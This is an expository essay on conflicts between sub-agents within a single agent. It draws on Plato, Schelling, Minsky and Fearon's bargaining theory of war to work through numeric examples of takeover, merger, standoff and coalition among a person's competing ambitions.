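# Conflicting sub-agents within one agent: whether one wins, they merge, or the division lasts

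## What sub-agents are, and how a conflict between them can end

A sub-agent is a part of an agent that one can describe as having its own goal and some influence over what the whole agent does. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use the idea to explain why people work against themselves, such as someone who sets an alarm for six and then switches it off to keep sleeping, or a smoker who swears off cigarettes and then looks for the packet. The idea can also apply to a company or a computer program, though most of the classic examples are human. A conflict between sub-agents can continue for years, or it can end when one gains lasting control, when they combine into a single agent with a compromise goal, or when they stay divided on stable terms.

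### Agents, utility functions and 100 free hours

An agent is anything that chooses among actions according to which outcomes it prefers. Decision theorists represent those preferences with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers more. The agent often can't tell which outcome an action will bring, so theorists multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products to get the action's expected utility. An expected utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

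Suppose a person has 100 free hours a month and two sub-agents, W and M. W's utility is w, the number of hours spent writing, and M's is m, the number of hours spent on music, where w + m is at most 100. The person must choose between a guaranteed 40 hours of writing and 60 of music, or a fair coin toss that gives all 100 hours to one activity. The toss has an expected utility of 50 for each sub-agent (half of 100 plus half of 0). W therefore prefers the toss, since the guaranteed option gives it only 40, while M prefers the guaranteed option, which gives it 60.

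Doubling all of W's utilities would change none of W's choices, so these numbers can't show whether an hour of writing matters more than an hour of music. Balancing W against M requires weights from some other source. Counting the hundredth hour as much as the first is a simplification. "W wants to write" is shorthand for saying that something in the person pushes towards writing steadily enough for an observer to predict behaviour from it; W need not think or feel anything.

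### Three senses of the word, and where they came from

Writers use "sub-agent" for parts of a mind that exist side by side, for one person at different times, and for processes that a mind starts to do a task. W and M are sub-agents in the first sense, which is also the oldest.

In the *Phaedo*, Plato attributed reasoning to the soul and thirst to the body, but in the *Republic* he placed the conflict between them inside the soul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* sets out his argument. He assumes that one thing can't take opposite attitudes to the same object at the same time with the same part of itself. A man who is thirsty but has reasoned that he shouldn't drink is both drawn to the drink and averse to it. Plato concludes that the man's soul must have at least two parts, one for each attitude.

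*The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic* (Singpurwalla, 2010) goes through the further cases that bring the number of parts to three. Leontius longs to look at the corpses of executed men and is furious with himself for it, which separates spirit, the source of anger and pride, from appetite. Odysseus comes home to find his maids flirting with his enemies. He is angry and wants to punish them, but he calculates that the moment is wrong, which separates spirit from reason. Plato compared the three parts to a human being, a lion and a many-headed beast, and described them as trying to persuade one another and sometimes agreeing. He thought reason should rule, with regard for the concerns of each part as well as the whole, and he criticised the man who holds his appetites down by compulsion and fear instead of persuading them.

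Sub-agents that coexist need not be active all the time. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, an essay on agents with inconsistent preferences, gives the example of Bob, a vegan who is also devoted to his family. His veganism shapes his daily shopping and his devotion to his family shapes his visits home, so the two rarely conflict until his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner. Whichever preference loses still affects his behavior, because he feels guilty and tries to compensate. If he eats the chicken, he donates to an animal charity, and if he refuses it, he is unusually grateful to his hosts.

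The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in people who are divided over time. His *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978) describes smokers who carry no cigarettes, so that they have to beg for each one, and dieters with their jaws wired shut. He said such people behave like two people in "a continual contest for control". The self with the long-term plan may be in command most of the time, but the wayward one needs only an occasional turn to wreck the plan. In a lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Schelling spoke of people "behaving as if two selves were alternately in command", but declined to say whether there really are two.

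The idea of sub-agents as processes that a mind starts for a purpose comes from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he built the mind out of small processes, which he called agents, each too simple to think. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder is in control and calls on others, such as Find and Get, to bring each block. In section 3.1, *Conflict*, Minsky added Wrecker, which knocks things down. If there is nothing to smash, Wrecker can put Builder to work. The tower may then be high enough for Wrecker's purpose before it is high enough for Builder's. Minsky noted that the simplest policy is to let Wrecker decide, since Wrecker started the job. When one process starts another, the second has a superior of a kind that Plato's lion and Schelling's dieter lack.

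Minsky thought the realistic case was messier. Suppose a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks, started both Builder and Wrecker. The longer those two conflict, the weaker Play-with-Blocks becomes against its own rivals. If the conflict spreads far enough upward, Eat or Sleep takes control of the child and the play ends. Minsky named this the Principle of Non-Compromise. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms*, a page of definitions from the book, gives its full wording, in which other agents take over and the conflicting ones are "dismissed".

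Minsky's parts also avoid a problem with Plato's. If inner conflict proves that a soul has parts, then a part that can reason and desire can presumably conflict with itself, so it must have parts of its own, and so on without end. Minsky insisted that none of his agents be intelligent. Builder looks from the outside as if it knows how to build towers, but it consists of a few switches turning each other on and off. Switches this simple can't scheme against each other, though, and whether the parts of a real mind count as agents is still disputed.

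The idea then spread to agent foundations, a branch of AI research that studies idealised agents, often mathematically. Much of the discussion has taken place on the forum LessWrong, whose index page *Subagents* lists posts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Which Parts Are 'Me'?" (2008) to Gunnar Zarncke's "The Friendly Telepath Problems" (February 2026). Many of the posts are about therapy, meditation or willpower. More formal work examines what a group of sub-agents looks like from outside. Its best-known claim, from *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), is that a committee whose members each hold a veto can represent any consistent set of preferences.

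### Takeover, merger, standoff, coalition

In a takeover, one sub-agent gains lasting control and the others lose their influence. If W takes over, the person writes for 100 hours a month and plays no music. If the person only writes this much for a month before a deadline, and then returns to music, W has won a victory but has not taken over. A takeover requires something that keeps M from returning, such as the person selling the piano and leaving the band. A reader's comment under *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* gives a reason to expect takeovers, using the example of the morning after a drunken party. The motive to be productive then has reason to shut out the motive to drink for good, and the motive to drink cares too little about the future to fight back.

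In a merger, a single agent replaces the sub-agents, and its utility function combines theirs. *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth's sequel to his own essay, discusses the argument that sub-agents will make contracts with one another until they amount to one such agent. If W and M merge into an agent with the utility function 2w + m, each hour of writing adds 2 and each hour of music adds 1, so the merged agent spends all 100 hours writing.

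That is the same timetable as under a takeover, and an observer who saw only ordinary months could not tell the two apart. The difference appears if building work next door makes the flat too noisy for writing, so that each hour of writing takes two more hours of travel to and from a library. With W in sole control, the person makes the trips and writes for 33 hours. In the merged agent, M's preference still counts, even in months when M gets no time. A free hour now allows either a third of an hour of writing, worth two thirds, or a full hour of music, worth 1, so the merged agent plays music all month.

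A merged agent need not spend all its time on one activity. If each extra hour of either activity is worth less than the one before, its utility function might be 2√w + √m. The best ordinary month under that function has 80 hours of writing and 20 of music.

If neither takeover nor merger happens, the division can last in two ways. One is a standoff, in which the sub-agents have no agreement but none gains by attacking another. W could get the piano sold, but M might first have an evening in control, long enough to delete the manuscript. If M deleted the manuscript, W might then get rid of the piano. So both leave things alone. These threats determine how the hours are divided, and some hours may be wasted on dithering.

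In a coalition the sub-agents also stay distinct, but they follow a shared decision rule. W and M might each get half the free hours, whatever happens to the price of writing. Such a rule can outlast the circumstances that produced it. Ngo's *Coalitional agency* describes agents in which unsophisticated sub-agents keep real influence over much cleverer ones because they locked it in early.

| Ending | What settles the timetable | Ordinary month | Month of building work |
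|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by W | W alone | 100 writing, 0 music | 33 writing, 0 music |
| Merger into 2w + m | The combined utility function | 100 writing, 0 music | 0 writing, 100 music |
| Standoff | What each could do to the other | Perhaps 45 writing, 40 music, 15 lost | Depends on how the threats have changed |
| Coalition | An agreed rule of half the free hours each | 50 writing, 50 music | 17 writing, 50 music |

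Many real conflicts are in none of these states. Someone who gives up smoking and relapses every spring for twenty years has a conflict that hasn't ended. Both sides can also lose, as Minsky's dismissed agents do. If W and M spend every evening fighting over whether the person sits at the desk or the piano, a third sub-agent that only wants to watch television may end up determining how the person spends the month.

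### How conflict inside an agent differs from conflict between people

Game theory is the obvious tool for conflicts like these, but it was designed for separate players. The textbook chapter *14.1 Multiagent Framework* assumes that each agent can act autonomously on its own information, that the outcome can depend on what all of them do, and that each acts to maximise its own utility. These assumptions are a good fit for two flatmates who share a studio, but a loose one for W and M.

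Unlike flatmates, W and M share a body, so neither can move out or outlive the other. An illness that halves the person's free time leaves fewer hours for them to divide. Their interests are opposed over how to divide 100 hours, since every hour for one is an hour less for the other, but both are better off if there are 100 hours to divide rather than 60. Neither can safely attack the other by damaging the person they both depend on.

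Two people who disagree can also act separately, but W and M share one pair of hands. Whichever controls the hands at a given moment controls nearly everything, which is why Schelling's wayward self can do so much in so little time. Sub-agents share more than hands. In Minsky's section 16.7, *Exploitation*, Thirst can't find or grasp a cup itself, so it has to work through See, Find and Get. If See is busy with another object at that moment, Get fetches the wrong thing.

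It is less clear how much the parts know about each other. Singpurwalla points out that Plato's three parts share the same information about their surroundings, and that each is immediately aware of what the others desire. If so, W can hardly bluff M. Minsky held that every part of the mind exploits the rest while knowing only what the other parts seem to do. On his view, W may not even know what M wants.

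Parts of one mind can directly change each other's strength, and perhaps each other's goals, whereas people who disagree can argue with, pay or threaten each other. In section 16.1, *Emotion*, Minsky gives the example of an agent called Work that uses Anger to subdue Sleep. Work can't arouse Anger by itself, so it triggers a fantasy about one Professor Challenger, which arouses Anger. Similarly, W might steer the person away from concerts and practice until the piano loses its appeal.

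Finally, sub-agents have no outside court to enforce their deals, whereas flatmates can sign a contract and sue. Suppose W proposes that writing gets all of this month and music gets all of the next. Both might prefer that to a month of squabbling, but once the first month is over, W has every reason to break the deal. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

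Successive selves are even worse off. A reviewer of Schelling's work observed in Partisan Review (1984) that they can't negotiate because they are never present together, and that the law mostly doesn't help. A man can't have his overeating self locked up on a "fat farm" against that self's will. He also can't make a binding agreement that others put him to death once his mind has decayed to a certain point, especially if the self who is then alive pleads against it.

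People can bring in somebody else to hold them to a plan. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses learns that, to hear the Sirens and live, he must stop his companions' ears with wax and have them tie him hand and foot. A book contract works similarly. W makes its promise to a publisher, who can hold the person to a deadline with the backing of a court. M can get outside help too, by joining an orchestra.

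## The case that one sub-agent takes over

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal that conflicts with it. A goal that can learn from experience will therefore learn to avoid such conflicts or to win them. Ngo went on to argue for coalitions, but the case for takeover can start from the same premise.

Say one sub-agent, W, wants to write and another, M, wants to play music. A broken laptop might take a few hours a year from W, while M can take 100 hours a month. If the drive to write adapts to whatever gets pages written, most of what it has to learn is about M. Perhaps the person writes more in weeks when they ignore the band's messages, and so they gradually stop answering them, without anyone needing to plan it.

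Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning* (the name is unrelated to the sub-agent W), proposed running a robot by a contest of this kind. Several agents inside the robot learn by trial and error and compete directly for control. More than one of them could run the robot alone if the others allowed it.

If W wins control for an evening, though, it still faces M the next day. If it gets the piano sold, it avoids every later contest. A sub-agent that has reason to win conflicts therefore has even more reason to disable its rival. But M has the same reason to disable W, and a fight between them wastes hours that both want. Whether fighting is worthwhile depends on how the winner's gain compares with the hours lost.

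### One month: why W and M should settle

Suppose W and M have a single month with 100 free hours, and either can start a fight. The fight might consist of broken plans, hidden sheet music and evenings lost to dithering. It uses up 20 hours, and each side has a 0.5 probability of winning the remaining 80. Each side therefore expects 0.5 × 80 = 40 hours from fighting.

W and M each do better with more than 40 of the 100 hours than by fighting, so both gain from any split that gives W between 40 and 60 hours. Economists and political scientists call these splits the bargaining range.

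The range exists even if one sub-agent is stronger than the other. Let p be W's chance of winning and d the fraction of the hours that the fight destroys. W expects p(1 − d) of the month's hours and M expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect 1 − d, so a peaceful split always leaves an extra fraction d for them to share. If W would win with probability 0.9, the range runs from 72 to 92 hours for W, so W gets more because it is stronger but still has no reason to fight.

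Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this argument about states. In his example, two players divide $100, and either can go to war instead. War costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so each expects $30 from it. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each at least $31. Fearon concluded that an explanation of a war has to show why the two sides couldn't agree on a split they both preferred, not just that each hoped to gain more than it would lose.

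Powell called this the inefficiency puzzle in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Strikes pose a similar puzzle, since the company and its workers both lose money. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell traced the approach to Schelling, the economist who described the divided smoker. Schelling wrote in 1960 that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations".

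The two sides may fight because they misjudge each other. If W and M each felt certain of winning, each would expect 80 hours from a fight, and no division of 100 hours gives both of them 80. States can stay wrong about each other for a long time because they hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their resolve. W and M are less able to do this if they have the same information, as Plato's parts of the soul do. Ignorance is a poor explanation for a long conflict even between armies. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war the fighters on both sides usually know each other's abilities, tactics and resolve. W and M may have had decades in the same body to learn these things about each other.

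The two sides may also want something that can't be divided. A person with one spare room might have space for a desk or a piano but not both. Fearon pointed out that people can usually get around this by taking turns, paying each other or drawing lots. Mafia families, for example, apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Tossing a coin for the room would give W and M an equal chance without wasting 20 hours. But the loser has no reason to accept the result if it can still fight. Powell therefore argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.

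### Ten months: why W attacks anyway

A commitment problem can make W attack even if it knows exactly how strong M is and the hours are easy to divide. Suppose the conflict lasts ten months, with 1,000 hours in all. A fight still uses up 20 hours in total, and the winner gets every hour that remains. In month one each side would win with probability 0.5, but from month two M would win with probability 0.9, perhaps because the band is about to get a weekly booking that the person would find very hard to give up.

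If W attacks in month one, the fight leaves 980 hours for the winner. W has an even chance of winning, so it expects 490 hours on average.

If W waits, M can give it at most the full 100 hours of month one. M could then start a fight over the remaining 900 hours. The fight would leave 880 hours for the winner, and M would expect to get 0.9 × 880 = 792 of them. M therefore won't accept less than 792, so W can get at most 108 of the 900, or 12 hours a month. Waiting is worth at most 100 + 108 = 208 hours to W, so W attacks.

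| What happens | W expects | M expects |
|---|---|---|
| W attacks in month one | 490 hours | 490 hours |
| W waits, and M concedes as much as it ever would | 208 hours | 792 hours |
| W and M share every month equally | 500 hours | 500 hours |

Both would rather have had 500 hours each. They can't reach that split because M would break the deal after the first month. M would then get 450 more hours by continuing to share equally, but could expect 792 from a fight. A more generous offer doesn't help. To make waiting as good for W as attacking, M would have to give W all of month one and 390 of the later hours. Keeping that promise would leave M with 510 hours, still far below 792. W can work this out in month one, so it has no reason to rely on the promise.

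This also leaves M worse off. M could count on at least 792 hours if W waited, but it expects only 490 because W attacks. M would give up its freedom to break its word if it could.

Fearon made this argument about states, using an endless series of periods instead of the example's ten months. Powell put it in terms of what each side can lock in. The side that is weak now has to promise its opponent at least as much as that opponent could lock in by force today. Once the weak side has grown strong, it may prefer to break the promise, and it will if the change is large and fast enough. The opponent foresees this and uses its strength while it still has it.

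W has a reason to attack now even if M would never attack it. In month two, W would probably give in and accept 12 hours a month, and as Fearon wrote, the declining side attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept". This can happen even if neither side is hostile or mistaken about the other. Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that the Russian army would go on growing. Russia might have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans too hard once it was stronger, but nobody could have held it to that. Fearon thought the fear of Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war, but he doubted that it caused the war by itself.

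### How large and how fast the shift has to be

W would attack even if M's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to only 0.6, instead of 0.9. If M's chance of winning from month two is q, W can get at most 1,000 − 880q hours by waiting, which is less than 490 once q is above about 0.58. A more destructive fight gives W more reason to wait, but with M's chance rising to 0.9, W would hold back only if a fight destroyed more than about 221 hours.

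The speed of the change matters more than its final size. Suppose M's chance of winning rises by five percentage points a month, from 0.5 in month one to 0.95 in month ten. M ends up even stronger than before, but now the two can avoid a fight. W could get 94 hours in the first month, ten fewer each month until it gets 14 in the ninth, and 14 again in the tenth. Each would get 500 hours in total.

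At the start of every month, both sides expect ten hours more from following this timetable than from fighting. In month two, for example, W has 406 hours still to come and would expect 0.45 × 880 = 396 from a fight, while M has 494 to come and would expect 484. M's strength grows slowly enough that the timetable can match it, so M never gains by breaking the deal. This fits Powell's conclusion that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war.

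M could also keep the peace by staying weaker. Fearon noted that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength, and that European powers sometimes let their rivals make matching gains for this reason. In the example, the person might turn down the weekly booking and play only occasional concerts, so that M's chance rises to 0.55 instead of 0.9. W could then get up to 516 hours by waiting, which is enough for a deal. M could keep as many as 510 hours under that deal, 20 more than it expects if W attacks. But M has to limit itself before W attacks, and in a way it can't reverse in month two.

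### Surprise attacks, small concessions and the cost of guarding

Sometimes the balance shifts because one side strikes first. Fearon imagined two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. In many conflicts, people keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again and could retaliate, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't retaliate.

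In the single-month case, if whichever sub-agent attacks by surprise wins with probability 0.8, a surprise attack gives either side an expected 0.8 × 80 = 64 hours. A deal would have to give each side at least 64 hours to remove the temptation to attack, but there are only 100 hours to divide. No split removes the temptation for both sides once a surprise attack succeeds more than 62.5% of the time, because attacking then yields more than 50 hours on average.

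Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first often causes wars on its own. European leaders had extreme views about this advantage in July 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more often makes other disputes harder to resolve, because it leaves fewer settlements that both sides can trust. The advantage may be greater inside a person than between armies, since the sub-agent under attack can't use the shared hands to defend itself.

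A concession can also shift the balance. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union. Fearon thought both countries clearly wished to avoid the war that followed. The islands mattered little, but the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Someone who has quit smoking may refuse a single cigarette for a similar reason. One cigarette does little harm, but it might revive the craving, which would be harder to resist the next day.

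Fearon noted that this argument for war applies only if even the smallest possible concession causes a jump in the other side's strength. Otherwise the two sides can trade in small steps and adjust as they go. A first cigarette after years without one may cause such a jump, but one more evening at the piano probably doesn't, so W has little reason to refuse it on these grounds.

Powell described another reason to fight that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Most models of war leave out the cost of deterring an attack. If a state has to pay that cost indefinitely, it may be cheaper to fight to try to remove the threat permanently.

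Suppose W and M stay equally strong throughout, but guarding against each other takes ten hours a month in total. W makes the person back up the manuscript and hide the copies, while M makes them check that nobody has advertised the piano. Ten months of peace would therefore use up 100 hours and leave each side 450. A fight would use up 20 hours and give each side an expected 490. Both would rather fight, as they would whenever guarding takes more than two hours a month in total. Someone who has spent years avoiding bars to stay sober is guarding against the wish to drink in the same way, and would save a great deal of effort if that wish were gone.

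### Long-term motives against myopic ones

W and M have so far looked equally far ahead. The reader who commented about the drunken party under *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* considers motives that don't, and credits Jake Mendel for the argument. The wish to drink is myopic. It cares only about the present or the very near future, so it has no reason to resist being shut out next month. The commenter concludes that in theory the long-term motive is likely to win eventually.

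This advantage can be large, as the ten-month example shows. Suppose the two are equally strong, W counts all ten months, and M counts only the current one. On the first day of month one, W gets the person to sign a contract with a dealer, who will collect the piano at the end of the month. Until then, W lets M have all 100 hours. M accepts this because it expects only 40 hours this month from a fight. W then takes over without a fight and has the other nine months to itself, a total of 900 hours. It would have expected 490 hours from fighting and 500 from sharing equally.

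For this plan to work, W has to act while losing month two's music is still too far away for M to care about, and in a way that M can't undo later. Once month two begins, M will want music as much as it did in month one. The morning after a party is a good time to give up drinking for the same reason, because the wish to drink is weak and the next party is some way off.

The asymmetry also appears in Fearon's model, where the declining side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ is the rival's chance of winning now, p₂ is its chance later, and c is what a fight costs the declining side. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the next period counts compared with this one. If δ is close to 0, the left-hand side is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so a myopic side never attacks to prevent a future loss. If δ is close to 1, the right-hand side is close to 0, and even a small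 rise in the rival's strength is enough to make the declining side attack. Fearon gave both states the same δ, but the condition comes from the declining side's choice alone, so one can apply it separately to a patient W and a myopic M.

The commenter doesn't claim that this usually happens. Plenty of people go on partying for years, and the commenter guesses at several reasons. The wish to drink is hard to suppress completely, especially once it is deeply ingrained, and advertising and social cues keep reviving it. The wish also isn't entirely myopic, because people make partying part of their identity and social image, and someone who thinks of themselves as the life of the party has a reason to care about next year's parties.

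That last point weakens the argument most, because a sub-agent doesn't need much foresight to start defending itself. An M that looked three months ahead would expect 0.5 × (300 − 20) = 140 hours from a fight. It would refuse 100 hours of music followed by none, so W could not take over with that offer. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to expect long-term motives to beat cravings and impulses, but it gives little reason to expect one lasting ambition to beat another, and writing and music are usually both lasting ambitions. The comment also supports its conclusion with a single imagined case, which includes people who keep drinking.

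### What the case assumes

W attacks in month one because it foresees what will happen in month two. Ngo admits in *Coalitional agency* that it is speculative to suppose sub-agents are aware of their situation, but he finds it hard to describe conflicts inside people without assuming some degree of awareness. A reader commenting on *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* is more doubtful, arguing that the parts of a human mind mostly act one after another and, when they do clash, follow stored rules of thumb with little strategy.

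A rule of thumb might sometimes be enough. "Never keep cigarettes in the house" works against the wish to smoke, and a person can follow it without thinking about next month. But Ngo's premise is about what a goal can learn from experience, and a goal can learn more from experience about winning small conflicts than about taking over. The drive to write can learn to win evenings because it has hundreds of them to practise on. Since it can sell the piano for good only once, it needs either foresight or a lesson from somebody else's life to do so on purpose.

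W also needs a way to disable M for good. The ten-month calculation assumes that the winner rules forever. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticised the theory of preventive war on this point, arguing that it doesn't explain how fighting removes the commitment problem that caused the war. They instead modelled war as a series of battles with chances to negotiate along the way.

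Their criticism matters a great deal for W. Suppose that a victory lasts only until the end of the month. If W wins in month one, M again has its 0.9 chance in month two. W has gained nothing for the later months, so the single-month argument applies again and both sides do better by settling. Selling a piano probably doesn't remove the wish to play one, and the person can always buy another. To win permanently, W would need to change the person's tastes or make a return to music so difficult that M could never bring it about.

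Finally, the case assumes that nobody can enforce a deal between the two sides. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses how AGIs, meaning AI systems with general abilities like those of humans, might make a deal binding. They could inspect copies of each other to check what they have committed to, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Human sub-agents can't be inspected this way, but a book contract might be enough. Suppose W takes all of month one, and the contract requires 44 hours of writing a month from month two. If a court would enforce it however strong M became, W would get 496 hours and M would get 504. Both would do better than the 490 they each expect from a fight, so W would have no reason to attack.

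## When three or more sub-agents hold each other in check

An enforceable contract can keep W from attacking M. A third sub-agent can also do this without a contract, because the winner of a fight between W and M may then have to face the third one alone.

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) shows when this happens. It studies regimes where no constitution or court can hold anyone to a deal. Sub-agents also have no outside authority to enforce their deals.

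### The elimination game

Each player in their game has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can remove everyone else for good. The survivors can repeat this until no group acts, and whoever remains divides the prize in proportion to power. Players can't make binding promises to spare anyone later, and they all think through to the end of the game before they join a group.

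A sub-agent's power can stand for how strongly it influences what the person does. Two sub-agents that both want to get rid of a third can combine their power. Here the stronger side always wins and fighting wastes no hours, so there is less reason to settle than when W and M had even chances and fighting wasted hours. If M has power 3 and W has power 4, W has more than half of the total, so it removes M and takes all 100 free hours a month.

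A third sub-agent, R, wants the person to run and has power 5. Total power is now 12, so removing a sub-agent takes more than 6. No sub-agent has that much alone, but any two together do. W and R could remove M, and if they stopped there, W would have 44 hours a month instead of 33. But R would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 units of power, so it would remove W next. W foresees this and refuses to join R.

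M refuses to join R against W for the same reason. It also refuses to join W against R, because W would then remove M. All three therefore survive in a standoff, with 25 hours for M, 33 for W and 42 for R. They have agreed on nothing, and W would prefer to be rid of both the others, but each possible attack needs a partner who would be removed next.

### How to find the survivors

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call a group self-enforcing if no smaller self-enforcing group inside it has more than half of its power. The definition refers to itself, but it isn't circular, because testing a group only requires knowing about smaller ones. The survivors of any game can be found in three steps:

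1. Count each single player as self-enforcing, since it has nobody left to fight.
2. Test every pair, then every group of three, and so on. A group fails if it contains a smaller self-enforcing group with more than half of its power.
3. If the full set of players passes, everyone survives. If it fails, look at the self-enforcing groups with more than half of all the power. The one with the least total power survives.

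The last step picks the least powerful of these groups because its members get larger shares in it than in any other group. They hold more than half of the power, so nothing can pass without them, and they will block every other proposal. The answer is unique unless two groups have the same power.

Suppose the person also has a sub-agent J, which wants overtime at work and has power 10. The total is now 22, so J needs more than 11 and can't win alone. But J is stronger than any two of the others combined, since even W and R have only 9 between them, so whoever helped J would be removed next. M, W and R have 12 together, so they remove J. They then stop, because they are back in the standoff of 3, 4 and 5.

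J loses everything despite being twice as strong as R. *Too Big to Prevail*, a working paper on coalitions whose members can renegotiate the split after they form, also predicts that a player can suffer from being too strong, and its experiments confirmed this. *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions* describes a laboratory game even closer to the one here. A randomly chosen player proposes a group, the others vote in turn, and the proposal passes if those in favour have more than half of the power present. The experimenters looked for behavioural habits that might explain why people depart from the theory. Both experiments test how people bargain with each other, so they are weaker evidence about the drives inside one person.

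### How a small change can end a standoff

One sub-agent can take over in this game only if it has more power than all the others combined. With two sub-agents, one always does unless they are equally powerful. With three or more, whether one does depends on how evenly they share the power. If R had power 8 instead of 5, it would have more than half of the total of 15 and would remove both M and W.

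The change from standoff to takeover is abrupt. With M at 3 and W at 4, raising R's power from 6.9 to 7.1 takes it from just under 50 hours a month to all 100. A few good weeks of training could raise R's power that much.

M's decline would be just as dangerous for W. If the person stopped practising and M's power fell below 1, R, with a power of 5, would outweigh W and M combined. W therefore has a reason to keep M going, even though M takes 25 hours a month that W would like for writing.

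A weak newcomer can also upset the balance. Suppose the person takes up gardening, which adds a sub-agent G with power 2. Together, G, M and W have 9 of the 14 units of power. They form a self-enforcing group, because none of them has more than half of the 9 and no pair of them would last. They remove R, the strongest of the four.

| Sub-agents and their power | Power needed to remove others | Survivors |
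|---|---|---|
| M 3, W 4 | More than 3.5 | W |
| M 3, W 4, R 5 | More than 6 | M, W and R |
| M 3, W 4, R 8 | More than 7.5 | R |
| M 3, W 4, R 5, J 10 | More than 11 | M, W and R |
| G 2, M 3, W 4, R 5 | More than 7 | G, M and W |

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin found that when players are almost equally strong, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last, where each size is double the previous one plus one. A group of four shrinks to three, because three players have more than half the power and no pair among them would be stable. Groups of five or six also shrink to three. A group of seven can last, because three of its members are too weak to remove the other four, and a group of four, five or six would itself break up. If a person had ten almost equal ambitions, the seven weakest would remove the three strongest.

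A binding contract can also end a standoff. If M and W could commit to sharing whatever was left, they would remove R, leaving M with 43 hours and W with 57. Each would prefer the other to R as a partner because R would take a larger share. The contract with a publisher prevented an attack in the two-party case, but this one would make it safe for M and W to attack R.

### Minsky's principle of non-compromise

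In the elimination game, sub-agents lose nothing in a standoff, but sub-agents that can't remove each other may still waste time getting in each other's way. Under Minsky's principle of non-compromise, such a conflict can let Eat or Sleep take over and end a child's game with blocks.

Minsky reasoned that agents competing for the same resources can block each other until none of them achieves anything. Their superior is competing too, and it weakens if its subordinates are slow to reach their goals. He thought people could see this in their own experience, since small distractions are easy to ignore while work is going well, but even the smallest can take over once something goes wrong with the work.

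The same thing can happen in the elimination game if quarrels use up power. M, W and R could remove J because they had 12 units against J's 10. If they spent their evenings fighting over the timetable and lost a quarter of their strength, they would have only 9. J would then have more than half of the total and would remove all three. They stay stronger than J only if they lose less than a sixth of their power.

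In *3.1 CONFLICT*, Minsky wrote that he would assume that conflicts tend to spread upward, and he offered no experiment to support the principle. He suggested a mechanism in *16.4 CROSS-EXCLUSION*, starting from an animal that is both hungry and thirsty and always serves the more urgent need. It walks north to find food, but after one bite it is more thirsty than hungry, so it sets out for a lake in the south. After one sip it is more hungry than thirsty, so it turns back north. It keeps going back and forth, growing hungrier and thirstier, because each need becomes the less urgent one as soon as the animal starts to satisfy it.

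Cross-exclusion prevents this by having each agent in a group send signals that suppress all the others. An agent that weakens also becomes less able to suppress its rivals, so even a small lead grows quickly. Suppose M, W and R start with activity levels of 3, 4 and 5, and in each round each loses a fifth of the others' combined activity. M falls to 1.2 in the first round and to zero in the second. W reaches zero in the fifth round, while R is still above 2.

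The same numbers produced a standoff in the elimination game, but here R wins because none of the sub-agents looked ahead, and M and W couldn't stop suppressing each other in order to resist R together. R's victory isn't necessarily a takeover, because Minsky's winner stays in control only until some strong outside influence changes the situation. A call from the band, for example, might bring M back. Minsky also thought that an agency that loses control can keep working internally and be ready for a later opportunity.

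Giving up control can be useful. In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) applies non-compromise to judging which of two amounts is greater. An administrator called Appearance answers "more" if an agent called Tall is active and "less" if an agent called Thin is active. If something looks both taller and thinner, Appearance gives no answer and another part of the mind decides. The conflict between Tall and Thin shows that appearance is a poor guide in this case, and averaging their answers would hide that.

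### How well the game fits a mind

Inner conflict can last. *The Mind as an Operating System* (2026), a conference paper on agency, cites a clinical record of stable, structured conflicts and argues that an agent needs governance rather than unity. However, "governance" suggests a coalition of sub-agents rather than a standoff between them.

Power is also less steady in a mind than in the elimination game. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* suggests that a preference's power depends partly on how often it comes to mind. People hardly notice their preference for a comfortable temperature, for example, until they are too hot or too cold. So a mind may contain three sub-agents while only two are active.

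Suppose an injury stops the person from running for the winter and R becomes inactive. W has power 4 against M's 3, so it could have the piano sold. If W looks ahead, it won't do this, because R will return in the spring with power 5 and W will need M to keep R in check. A short-sighted W would remove M and then lose everything to R when R returned.

Losing a conflict can make a preference stronger for a while, because guilt keeps it on the person's mind. Bob, the vegan whose family cooks him chicken, might instead decide that his family is disappointing anyway for not being vegan. That would weaken the losing preference, which is to please them, though it might not remove it.

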